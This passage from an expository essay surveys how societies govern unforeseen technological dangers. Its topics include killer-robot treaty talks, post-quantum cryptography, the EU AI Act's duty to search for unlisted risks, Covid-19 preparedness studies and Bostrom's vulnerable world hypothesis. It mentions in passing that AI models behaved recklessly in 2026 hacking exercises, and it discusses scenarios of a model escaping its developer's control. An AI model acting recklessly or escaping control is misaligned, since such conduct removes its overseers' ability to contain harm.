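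Human Rights Watch accepted that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that blinding lasers would not have, but thought this made a ban more urgent. That is a good argument for wanting a ban, but a revolutionary weapon is also harder to ban in advance, because the more a weapon would change war, the more a country gives up by renouncing it.

The talks went roughly as Crootof expected. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2021 most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes that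 report as "significantly watered down".

On 21 November 2026 the members finally agreed to draft rules over the next two years. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but nobody has committed to one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on "develop". The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

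The need for consensus can't be the whole explanation, because the laser ban needed it too. In 1995, by the last preparatory meeting, only the United States openly opposed a protocol, and it had little to lose by changing its position. In 2026, several military powers were already investing heavily in autonomy. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say a few armed drones that can strike targets independently are already deployed in conflict zones, so it may soon be too late to ban such weapons before they are first used.

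Countries that want a ban could leave the convention's talks and write their own treaty, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. There are enough of them to do so, since 163 states supported a UN resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations. The main military powers would probably stay out at first. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, although over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile.

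### Making the vulnerable part replaceable

Engineers who design encryption face a similar problem, because they can't know which mathematical discovery will break a code. Public-key encryption depends on a problem that is easy to set and seems very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system from the 1970s, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number. A large enough quantum computer could do this quickly, and nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't.

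*Cryptographic agility* means designing a system so that its owners can replace the encryption method without rebuilding the rest of the system. A rule can require this without naming the method that will fail or the one that should replace it. Such a rule applies Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a public competition since 2016 to find cryptographic methods that quantum computers can't break. In July 2022 it chose one for exchanging keys and kept four others under study, including SIKE, which uses maps between elliptic curves. Researchers had studied the mathematics behind SIKE for about a decade. Weeks after the July decision, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru in Belgium published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. They used a 1997 theorem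 that encryption specialists had overlooked.

SIKE's failure resembles the late discovery of nuclear winter, since in both cases the knowledge needed to see the problem had been published years earlier in another field. The failure did little damage because NIST had not made SIKE a standard and had other candidates. The competition had invited everyone to attack the methods before anyone depended on them, which allowed trial and error while mistakes would do little harm.

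The method NIST had chosen, now called ML-KEM, could fail in the same way, so in March 2025 NIST picked a backup called HQC. ML-KEM relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while HQC relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in scrambled data. A second lattice method might have been faster, but a single discovery about lattices could have broken both. Engineers can also encrypt a message with two methods, so that an attacker has to break both to read it.

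Replaceable parts help only if people replace them. NIST told US agencies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys after 2013, but some old systems still use keys of that size. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*, a September 2026 article on PostQuantum.com, reports that people working with AI coding agents broke it twice that month, reaching 862 bits and then, 16 days later, 896. The agents mostly adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

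Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two further weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. By then, organisations had had more than ten years to move to longer keys or newer methods, and those that had done so had little to fear from these weaknesses.

Agility has its own risks, because a system that accepts several methods may still accept a bad one. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many web browsers and sites into using weak keys left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Replacing a method also can't protect messages that someone has already copied to decrypt later. And the approach only works for systems with parts that people can replace, such as computer networks, and not for systems like the ozone layer.

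### Requiring companies to look for unlisted risks

AI is hard to regulate by any of these methods, because one model has thousands of uses and its makers don't know everything it can do. The European Union's AI Act therefore requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply.

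The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for others. They start from broad kinds of harm, consider what their model can do and how people might use it, and decide which of the resulting risks could be systemic. Their tests must include some open-ended exploration to look for unexpected behaviour. They must also report serious incidents, so that a risk they missed can go on the list later.

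This is one of the few legal arrangements that directly addresses dangers nobody has identified. Its main weakness is that the developer does the searching and has a financial reason to find little. A regulator will also struggle to prove that a company overlooked a risk that the regulator hasn't thought of either. Checking how the company searched would be easier. The regulator could ask who took part, how long they had, whether outsiders could contribute, and why the company rejected each candidate risk.

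Even an honest search for dangers can miss them. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of how recklessly its models would behave in the hacking exercises of 2026, although cyberattacks and loss of control were both familiar risks.

Dangers that fall between two categories may be especially easy to miss. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies treat each kind of hazard separately. They set no clear trigger, for example, for a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. An open-ended duty could cover both cases, but only if people who study different hazards talk to each other.

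Mengesha proposes a public register where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in various scenarios. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they didn't act as promised. Nobody has tried this, and someone would still have to think of the scenarios. But comparing the plans could reveal that two organisations each expect the other to act.

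Any rule of this kind faces a political difficulty that Beckstead and Ord describe. The rule burdens a few companies and regulators, who notice it, while its benefits are spread over everyone and mostly invisible. A search for unlisted risks is easy to cut because nobody can point to the disaster it prevented.

### A short test

Five questions help to judge a rule for a technology that does not exist yet:

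- Would it still apply if someone caused the same harm by a different method?
- Who has to notice that it is out of date, and who pays them to look?
- Can its members or regulators change it faster than the technology changes?
- Could an outsider detect a violation?
- What would the countries or companies that obey it have to give up?

Suppose that governments in 1930 had banned any single weapon able to destroy a city, and had agreed to meet whenever scientists discovered a major new source of energy. The ban would have covered the atomic bomb without mentioning fission, and the discovery of fission would have triggered a meeting by early 1939. But inspectors would have been looking for enormous stocks of ordinary explosives, and a country that expected to be at war within months would have had a strong reason to build the bomb in secret. Still, diplomats would have heard about fission from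 physicists six years before Hiroshima, when no country had a bomb to give up.

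## Do general emergency capacities work when a surprise arrives?

No society has faced an unforeseen technological catastrophe, so nobody has seen how well hospitals, emergency plans and governments would cope with one. The evidence has to come from the nearest cases, chiefly Covid-19. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, puts the toll at about 22 million excess deaths worldwide.

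Covid-19 was an easier test than a truly unfamiliar danger would be. Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, and one of the inquiry's expert witnesses called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. The virus was new, but doctors knew roughly how to slow a virus down. It killed about 1% or fewer of the people who caught it, so most of those who ran power stations, farms and ministries survived and kept working. It also took weeks to spread, which let some countries copy others. Officials faced the same problem whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, which scientists still disagree about.

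These differences make the failures more informative than the successes. A government that could not trace the contacts of people with a familiar kind of virus would probably do no better against something stranger, while a vaccine factory that did very well against Covid-19 might be useless against a danger that isn't a disease.

### Planning for influenza

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), the government never properly tested this strategy. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers did not apply or adapt it, and they eventually abandoned it.

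Most importantly, Britain lacked a system that could expand quickly in an outbreak to test people, trace their contacts and isolate those who might be infectious. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore had planned such systems after SARS and MERS, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, which raised the question of how quarantine would work, but nobody built the system. Britain gave up community testing in spring 2020, just as Covid-19 was taking off.

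The planners had also given little thought to preventing a pandemic's spread, or to how strict measures would affect schools, jobs and people who were already poor or ill. When the government ordered everyone to stay at home on 23 March 2020, it was improvising a policy that Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". So many committees shared responsibility that the inquiry's charts of them became known as "spaghetti diagrams".

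Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Thomas House, a University of Manchester statistician quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks the popular version of this claim, that Britain prepared for flu and not Covid, makes little sense. Another expert quoted there points out that the plans ignored the possibility of holding back the infection until a vaccine was ready, which would have been a mistake with influenza too. This seems right, because a severe new influenza would also have called for mass testing, which Britain would not have had. The planners' main mistake was choosing one response in advance, and adding coronaviruses to the list of diseases would not have corrected it.

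Hallett's recommendations partly reflect this. British officials had relied on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", planning for one bad but plausible version of each emergency. She recommends that they consider a range of versions and concentrate on the features that make any germ dangerous, such as how easily it spreads, how many it kills and whether people pass it on before they feel ill. She also recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and "red teams" of outsiders to look for weaknesses in official plans.

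New Zealand did well with much the same kind of plan. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) reports that it too had focused on influenza, and that its leaders had not considered closing the border or running quarantine hotels, the measures that worked best. They adopted both anyway. Other countries could not simply have copied New Zealand, which is a remote island country and had some weeks' warning. But its leaders dropped a plan that didn't fit while there was still time, and being able to do that may matter more for an unknown danger than having the right plan.

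Britain also had success with a capacity it hadn't built for pandemics. Its health service already had staff in ordinary hospitals who enrolled patients in medical trials. In March 2020 researchers at Oxford used this network to start a trial called RECOVERY, which enrolled its first patient nine days after they drafted the protocol. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The network could test any drug for any disease, so it didn't matter that planners had expected influenza. Hallett wants researchers to design more studies in advance and keep them "hibernated" until an outbreak.

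### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two other organisations published the first Global Health Security Index. It ranked 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international rules, and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first, the United Kingdom second, South Korea ninth, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th. By the end of 2021, the United States had reported roughly 2,500 Covid-19 deaths per million people, compared with about ten in New Zealand.

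Researchers soon checked whether these two countries were typical. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index and on the World Health Organization's evaluations with their deaths in the first half of 2020. Neither set of scores predicted deaths well, and if anything, countries with higher scores had more deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that this relationship changed over time in the larger countries of the European Union and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that countries rated as better prepared had higher death rates. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that those countries had lower death rates.

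Better-prepared countries appeared to fare worse early in the COVID-19 pandemic partly because they missed fewer of their infections and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that their records were more complete. They also had older populations, and the virus reached them sooner. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the puzzle to these causes. The better results of these countries later in the pandemic may also be weaker evidence for preparation than they seem, because rich countries had bought most of the vaccine by 2021.

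Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, tried to allow for such differences in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They estimated infections from several sources instead of trusting official counts, and separated the share of people who caught the virus from the share of infected people who died. They then worked out what each figure would have been if every country had average conditions. These conditions included climate, altitude, income and crowding for infections, and age, weight and smoking for deaths. They compared the adjusted figures with 12 preparedness scores, seven measures of health care and about ten social and political measures.

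Neither the preparedness scores nor the measures of health care had a meaningful link with either outcome, but trust was linked with infections. Countries where more people said that most people can be trusted had fewer infections, and trust in government had a similar but weaker link. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have prevented about 40% of the world's infections (plausible range 24% to 51%). For trust in government, the figure is about 13%. Where vaccines were widely available, more trusting countries also vaccinated more of their people. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found a similar pattern within one country.

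A correlation across countries can't show that trust prevented infections. More trusting countries also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, so any of the three could explain the correlation. Some of the trust surveys took place during the pandemic, when a government's success may have made people more trusting. The conditions the study adjusted for left about 60% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

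The finding on preparedness is also weaker than it looks, because Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income first. Rich countries tend to score higher, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect they were looking for. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that among 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but most of the link disappeared when rich and poorer countries were analysed separately. Jang, Choi and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect a country's general level of development. Two parts of the index, early detection and the wider risk environment, were still associated with fewer deaths in 2021. However, the study used the index's 2021 edition, so some of the scores may reflect what countries built after the virus arrived.

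A capacity can matter a great deal without showing up in these comparisons, because governments also have to use it. Suppose that protection is capacity multiplied by the share of it that a government uses in time. A country with a capacity of 80 that uses a quarter of it gets 20, while a country with a capacity of 50 that uses four-fifths gets 40. Index compilers can count laboratories and read plans, but whether a prime minister will act in the first week and whether the public will cooperate are much harder to score.

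### Vaccines from earlier research

Covid-19 vaccines are the clearest case of earlier work helping against a new threat. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and within days Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had chosen a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. In early December, Britain approved a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. Before that, the usual example of a fast vaccine was the one against mumps in the 1960s, which took about four years to develop.

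Two lines of research made this possible. One concerned the *spike*, the protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and the most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape, so a vaccine should show the immune system a spike that hasn't changed yet. Researchers studying MERS found that they could lock the spike in its earlier shape by swapping two of its amino acids for stiffer ones, and published the method in 2017. In January 2020 they made the same two changes at the matching places in the new virus's spike.

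The other line of research produced a *vaccine platform*, a delivery method that can be reused for different targets. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions that cells follow to make a protein. To aim an mRNA vaccine at a new virus, a company only has to change the instructions. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked out how to alter the RNA chemically so that the body would not attack it before cells could use it. None of these researchers knew that Covid-19 was coming, and much of their work had nothing to do with coronaviruses.

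Earlier research only partly explains how quickly the vaccines arrived. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. And so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced clear results within months, which would not happen with a rare disease.

Some well-prepared candidates also failed. The drug company Merck tried the carrier virus from its successful Ebola vaccine, but the immune response was too weak, and it gave up in January 2021. The German company CureVac used mRNA and the locked spike but left out the chemical alteration, and its vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases. CureVac also gave a smaller dose and faced newer variants, so the missing alteration may not fully explain the result. An expert could reasonably have backed either company beforehand. The world got its vaccines quickly partly because governments had backed several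 methods at once, much as Wildavsky recommended for energy.

### Disease X

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. It stands for a germ that isn't yet known to make people ill but could cause a pandemic. Covid-19 was a Disease X when it appeared. The entry is a reminder to officials to keep some money and staff free for a disease that isn't on the list, though laboratories can't study a virus before someone finds it.

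In the *prototype-pathogen* approach, researchers prepare for new viruses by studying one or two members of each virus family known to infect people, of which there are only about 25. They learn which proteins a vaccine should target, what shape those proteins should have and what kind of immune response protects an animal. They then take a trial vaccine through early safety tests. If a related virus starts an outbreak, they already have most of the vaccine design, as they did for Covid-19 from earlier work on MERS. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, hopes to use this approach to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus.

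Studying virus families is an efficient way to deal with a very large number of unknown viruses. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry more than 1.5 million undescribed viruses, about half of which might be able to infect people. Nobody could make a vaccine for each, but studying 25 families is feasible.

The approach depends on the surprise belonging to a family that researchers have studied and whose members are alike in the ways that matter. HIV shows that knowing a related virus may not be enough. Scientists had found a related human virus just before AIDS was recognised in 1981, but HIV changes so quickly and hides so well that there is still no vaccine, and it has killed about 40 million people. A germ designed to evade existing vaccines might be just as difficult. A mirror bacterium would be worse, because it would have no close natural relatives to study. Researchers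 could at least start from published descriptions of it, which they would not have for an organism that nobody had imagined.

Platforms also need steady funding. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Companies still know how to make the vaccines, but teams and factories left idle for several years are hard to restart quickly.

### Plans for any emergency

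Emergency managers prepare for events they can't foresee through *all-hazards planning*, which organises a plan by task instead of by cause. Almost any disaster requires someone to warn the public, treat the injured, find shelter for people, restore power and decide who is in charge. The main plan covers these tasks once, and short additions cover what is specific to a flood or a chemical leak. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency has long recommended this method to states and cities.

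Preparing for one disaster can help with another, as it did in New York City in September 2001. The city lost its emergency operations centre in the attack because it was in a building beside the Twin Towers. But the city had been setting up a pier on the Hudson River for an exercise on 12 September, in which staff would practise handing out medicine after a biological attack. Within days it was running its response from that pier. The response needed the same things as the exercise, such as space, telephones and people who knew each other's jobs. The city was lucky with the date, though, and one case can't show how often this happens.

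Boyd and Wilson would extend this to catastrophes by planning for harmful conditions, such as darkened skies or a long power cut. That requires someone to have authority over the whole response. Britain has assigned each type of emergency to a lead department, so the health ministry was in charge of a pandemic that also closed the schools and much of the economy. Hallett wants to abolish that arrangement and have the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the departments, lead the response to any emergency on this scale.

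Standard emergency tasks can still be wrong for a particular danger. Moving families into a crowded sports hall is sensible after a flood but dangerous during an epidemic. Many plans also count on help from neighbouring regions, which works only if those regions are not facing the same emergency. In 2020, countries that would normally have sent each other masks and ventilators were bidding against each other for them.

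International emergency capacities are less developed. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform for shocks that affect several parts of the world and several areas of life at once. He wanted authority, agreed in advance, to bring governments, UN agencies, banks and companies together for a limited time as soon as such a shock began. The platform would not have been a new organisation with its own staff. A March 2023 policy brief listed shocks it might cover, including pandemics, cyberattacks and accidents in space. The list also included unforeseen "black swan" events, which few international proposals have explicitly covered.

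Some governments feared that the platform would duplicate existing bodies or give the Secretary-General too much power. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the General Assembly did not grant the standing authority, but asked the Secretary-General to draft procedures for calling and ending "emergency platforms" for governments to consider. This postponed the most important part of the proposal, which was to settle in advance who may act in an emergency. An agreed procedure could still save some days of argument, though it would not oblige any government to send money or supplies.

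### Adapting to AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what AI systems can do and who has them. They want adaptation to supplement controls on the systems themselves, which they expect to weaken as the technology gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can supervise a few large developers much more easily than thousands of small ones.

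They describe three points at which to intervene. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails meant to trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can *avoid* some of the attempts by keeping staff addresses private. It can *defend* itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted earlier among the real ones can help *remedy* some of the damage.

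These measures all target a named threat. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more generally, to mean a society's capacity to repeatedly find and assess risks, choose responses, carry them out, and check whether they work. A society with this capacity might handle a new threat well without having predicted it, provided it survives its first encounter with the threat. The researchers admit that this process can be very slow. It took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and society may not have that long to respond to AI.

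The idea has gained support. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government institutes, helped write Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The new edition adds a fourth, on societal resilience, because increasing accidents and misuse showed that prevention was not enough. It calls for research on patching software faster, screening DNA orders and sharing incident reports, as competing aircraft makers do with accident data.

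Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents, and that societies get better at recovering from disruption through practice but have few chances to practise. They therefore want people to treat today's smaller harms as training for larger ones. That seems sensible for cyberattacks, which happen every day, but it will help less if the next serious harm is of a different kind. Their document lists research topics and comes with no budget or obligations.

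The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. These are all named dangers, so most of this is targeted preparation under a broader label. The biological work comes closest to covering surprises, because it favours defences that work whether or not the germ is known, such as protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air. Much of the foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, which gives other funders a reason to support groups that may need to criticise the company.

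The most practical proposals come from Jackson (2026), a researcher at RAND. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, because companies are connecting unpredictable systems to networks that are already complicated and fast. The proposals aim to limit how far each accident spreads. Companies could cap the number of orders an AI agent can place in an hour, so that one mistake doesn't become thousands. Power companies and hospitals could keep a way of working without AI, even if it costs more. These measures are meant for frequent and expensive accidents. Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, so we can't assume the measures would stop an existential catastrophe.

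Jackson also considers which existing emergency skills would carry over. If an AI system causes a blackout, emergency services can look after people much as they would after a storm. Repairing the grid would be different, because instead of clearing fallen trees, crews would have to find and stop a program, possibly in a data centre that runs programs for hundreds of other customers. Firefighters have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear who may disconnect a data centre that also serves a hospital. Jackson wants states and cities to settle this beforehand and rehearse it with the companies involved, since negotiations that begin during an emergency might not finish in time.

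## Can preparing for unknown dangers do harm?

Some preparations, such as a store of food, are hard to abuse, but an official with the power to disconnect a data centre in an emergency can also use it for a bad reason. Governments that want protection against any invention, including those nobody can describe, may seek much greater powers, and the most thorough proposal would involve watching everyone all the time.

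### An urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and that they can't undo an invention once they've made it.

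Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

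The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15% of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade, so civilization might still recover.

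| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives are enough | A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a: "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using a technology destructively | A reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them |
| Type 2b: "worse global warming" | Very many people gain by each doing slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
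| Type 0: "surprising strangelets" | People use a technology without seeing its danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Bostrom does not argue that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom considers stopping all technological development unrealistic and ruinously expensive, though he favours avoiding some dangerous lines of research. He also expects little from changing people's motives, because nobody knows how few attackers a future weapon would need. Suppose a million people would use such a weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would still leave enough in about 95% of cases.

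That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Restraining states would require either an institution that could make them cooperate or a superpower strong enough to impose a solution.

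Bostrom leaves open whether building all this would be good overall, and says little about the drawbacks because they are well known. But he argues that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that nothing else may offer general protection. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and closer monitoring of the companies that make DNA.

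Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A blogger might work out how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving governments hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be dangerous.

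Neither policing nor global governance would help much with the "surprising strangelets" type, which is the closest of the four to an unknown unknown. In this type, even people who cooperate perfectly go ahead with a dangerous experiment because they wrongly think the benefits outweigh the risks, and a world government could make the same mistake.

Surveillance also works poorly when nobody knows what to look for. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Nielsen imagines showing the Manhattan Project to a nineteenth-century military leader. The leader could tell from the project's size and secrecy that it mattered, but could not work out what the uranium was for.

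### Steering invention instead

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. For most of his life he assumed the world was friendly, but he now takes seriously the possibility that it is vulnerable.

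People could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there would have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once someone knew enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, they might set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows why a long safe history may be weak evidence of safety.

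Nielsen would still prefer to avoid mass surveillance by changing the incentives for inventors. Markets supply safety well when harm is quick and visible. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. After several crashed, its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when harm is slow or falls on strangers, as with leaded petrol. Nielsen wants institutions that make protective inventions profitable and dangerous ones more expensive, perhaps through a tax on dangerous AI.

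A tax requires someone to put a price on the harm. Three successive US administrations valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200, even though scientists had studied climate change for decades. Nobody could set a sensible tax on an unimagined danger. Rewards for broadly protective inventions, such as better air filters, avoid this problem.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. He argues that new technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map these connections and identify the catastrophic technologies, or "black balls", before anyone develops them. Past forecasts suggest that such a map would predict which technologies are possible better than it would predict their effects. A good map might also help attackers find dangerous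 technologies.

Nielsen accepts that some extra surveillance may be necessary as a last resort, and looks for ways to limit the power it gives. Under one proposal, companies that make DNA would keep encrypted records of their orders. If a new germ appeared, an outside authority could unlock the records to check whether anyone had ordered its genes. This would work even if nobody had known beforehand that those genes were dangerous. It could help investigators find the germ's source, but it would not prevent the first outbreak.

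### Powers without a natural end

Unlike a flood, an undefined threat has no visible end, so officials can keep justifying the emergency powers they were given to deal with it. They can credit those powers if nothing happens and ask for more if something does.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call governments' tendency to tighten their control in emergencies the "Stomp Reflex". They give the example of the Patriot Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed only in 2020.

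Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because they threatened civilization. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States responded by giving the president alone the power to launch them and by keeping far more secrets from voters. The military reason was speed, since a missile could arrive in about half an hour, too soon for a debate in Congress. Bostrom's case for standby surveillance also rests on speed, so such surveillance could concentrate power in a similar way.

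Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Badly run governments may both use more of these powers and handle disasters worse, so the powers may not have caused the extra deaths. Ćirković adds that oppression might create more people who want to destroy civilization, which is plausible, although his main example comes from a novel.

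Emergency powers do sometimes end. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, as the act provided. But that law dealt with a named disease, and ministers could hardly claim the emergency was continuing once most people had gone back to normal life.

### Who decides what counts as a risk

Someone has to judge which speculative dangers justify such powers. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for research on extreme risks, argue that a small group's beliefs have shaped the whole field. They call these beliefs the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that advanced technology could give enormous numbers of future beings excellent lives, that losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss.

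These beliefs affect what researchers count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction. They doubt that most people would agree. They also note that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and gets much of its money from a few technology billionaires.

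The charge seems especially important for unknown dangers. Astronomers can correct a biased estimate of asteroid risk by counting asteroids, but unknown dangers can't be counted, so an estimate of their risk depends heavily on who makes it. Ord's 1 in 30 estimate and the three layers of defence both came from the Future of Humanity Institute. That doesn't make either wrong, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct. Their objection is also weaker when applied to extinction, which they agree most people want to avoid.

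They want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which future is best, and they want groups of ordinary citizens to debate proposed policies before governments adopt them. Such debates seem a good way to decide which risks are worth taking, because the answer depends partly on values, but they may do less to reveal new dangers. The people who worked out nuclear winter succeeded because they knew about different sciences, and a representative group of citizens might include nobody with that knowledge.

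### The cost of precaution

Even a fair and open process has to decide how much evidence to require before acting. The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should sometimes act against a possible harm before they have proof. Gee notes in *More or less precaution?* that many laws and constitutions now include it. In its weak form, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. The strong form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

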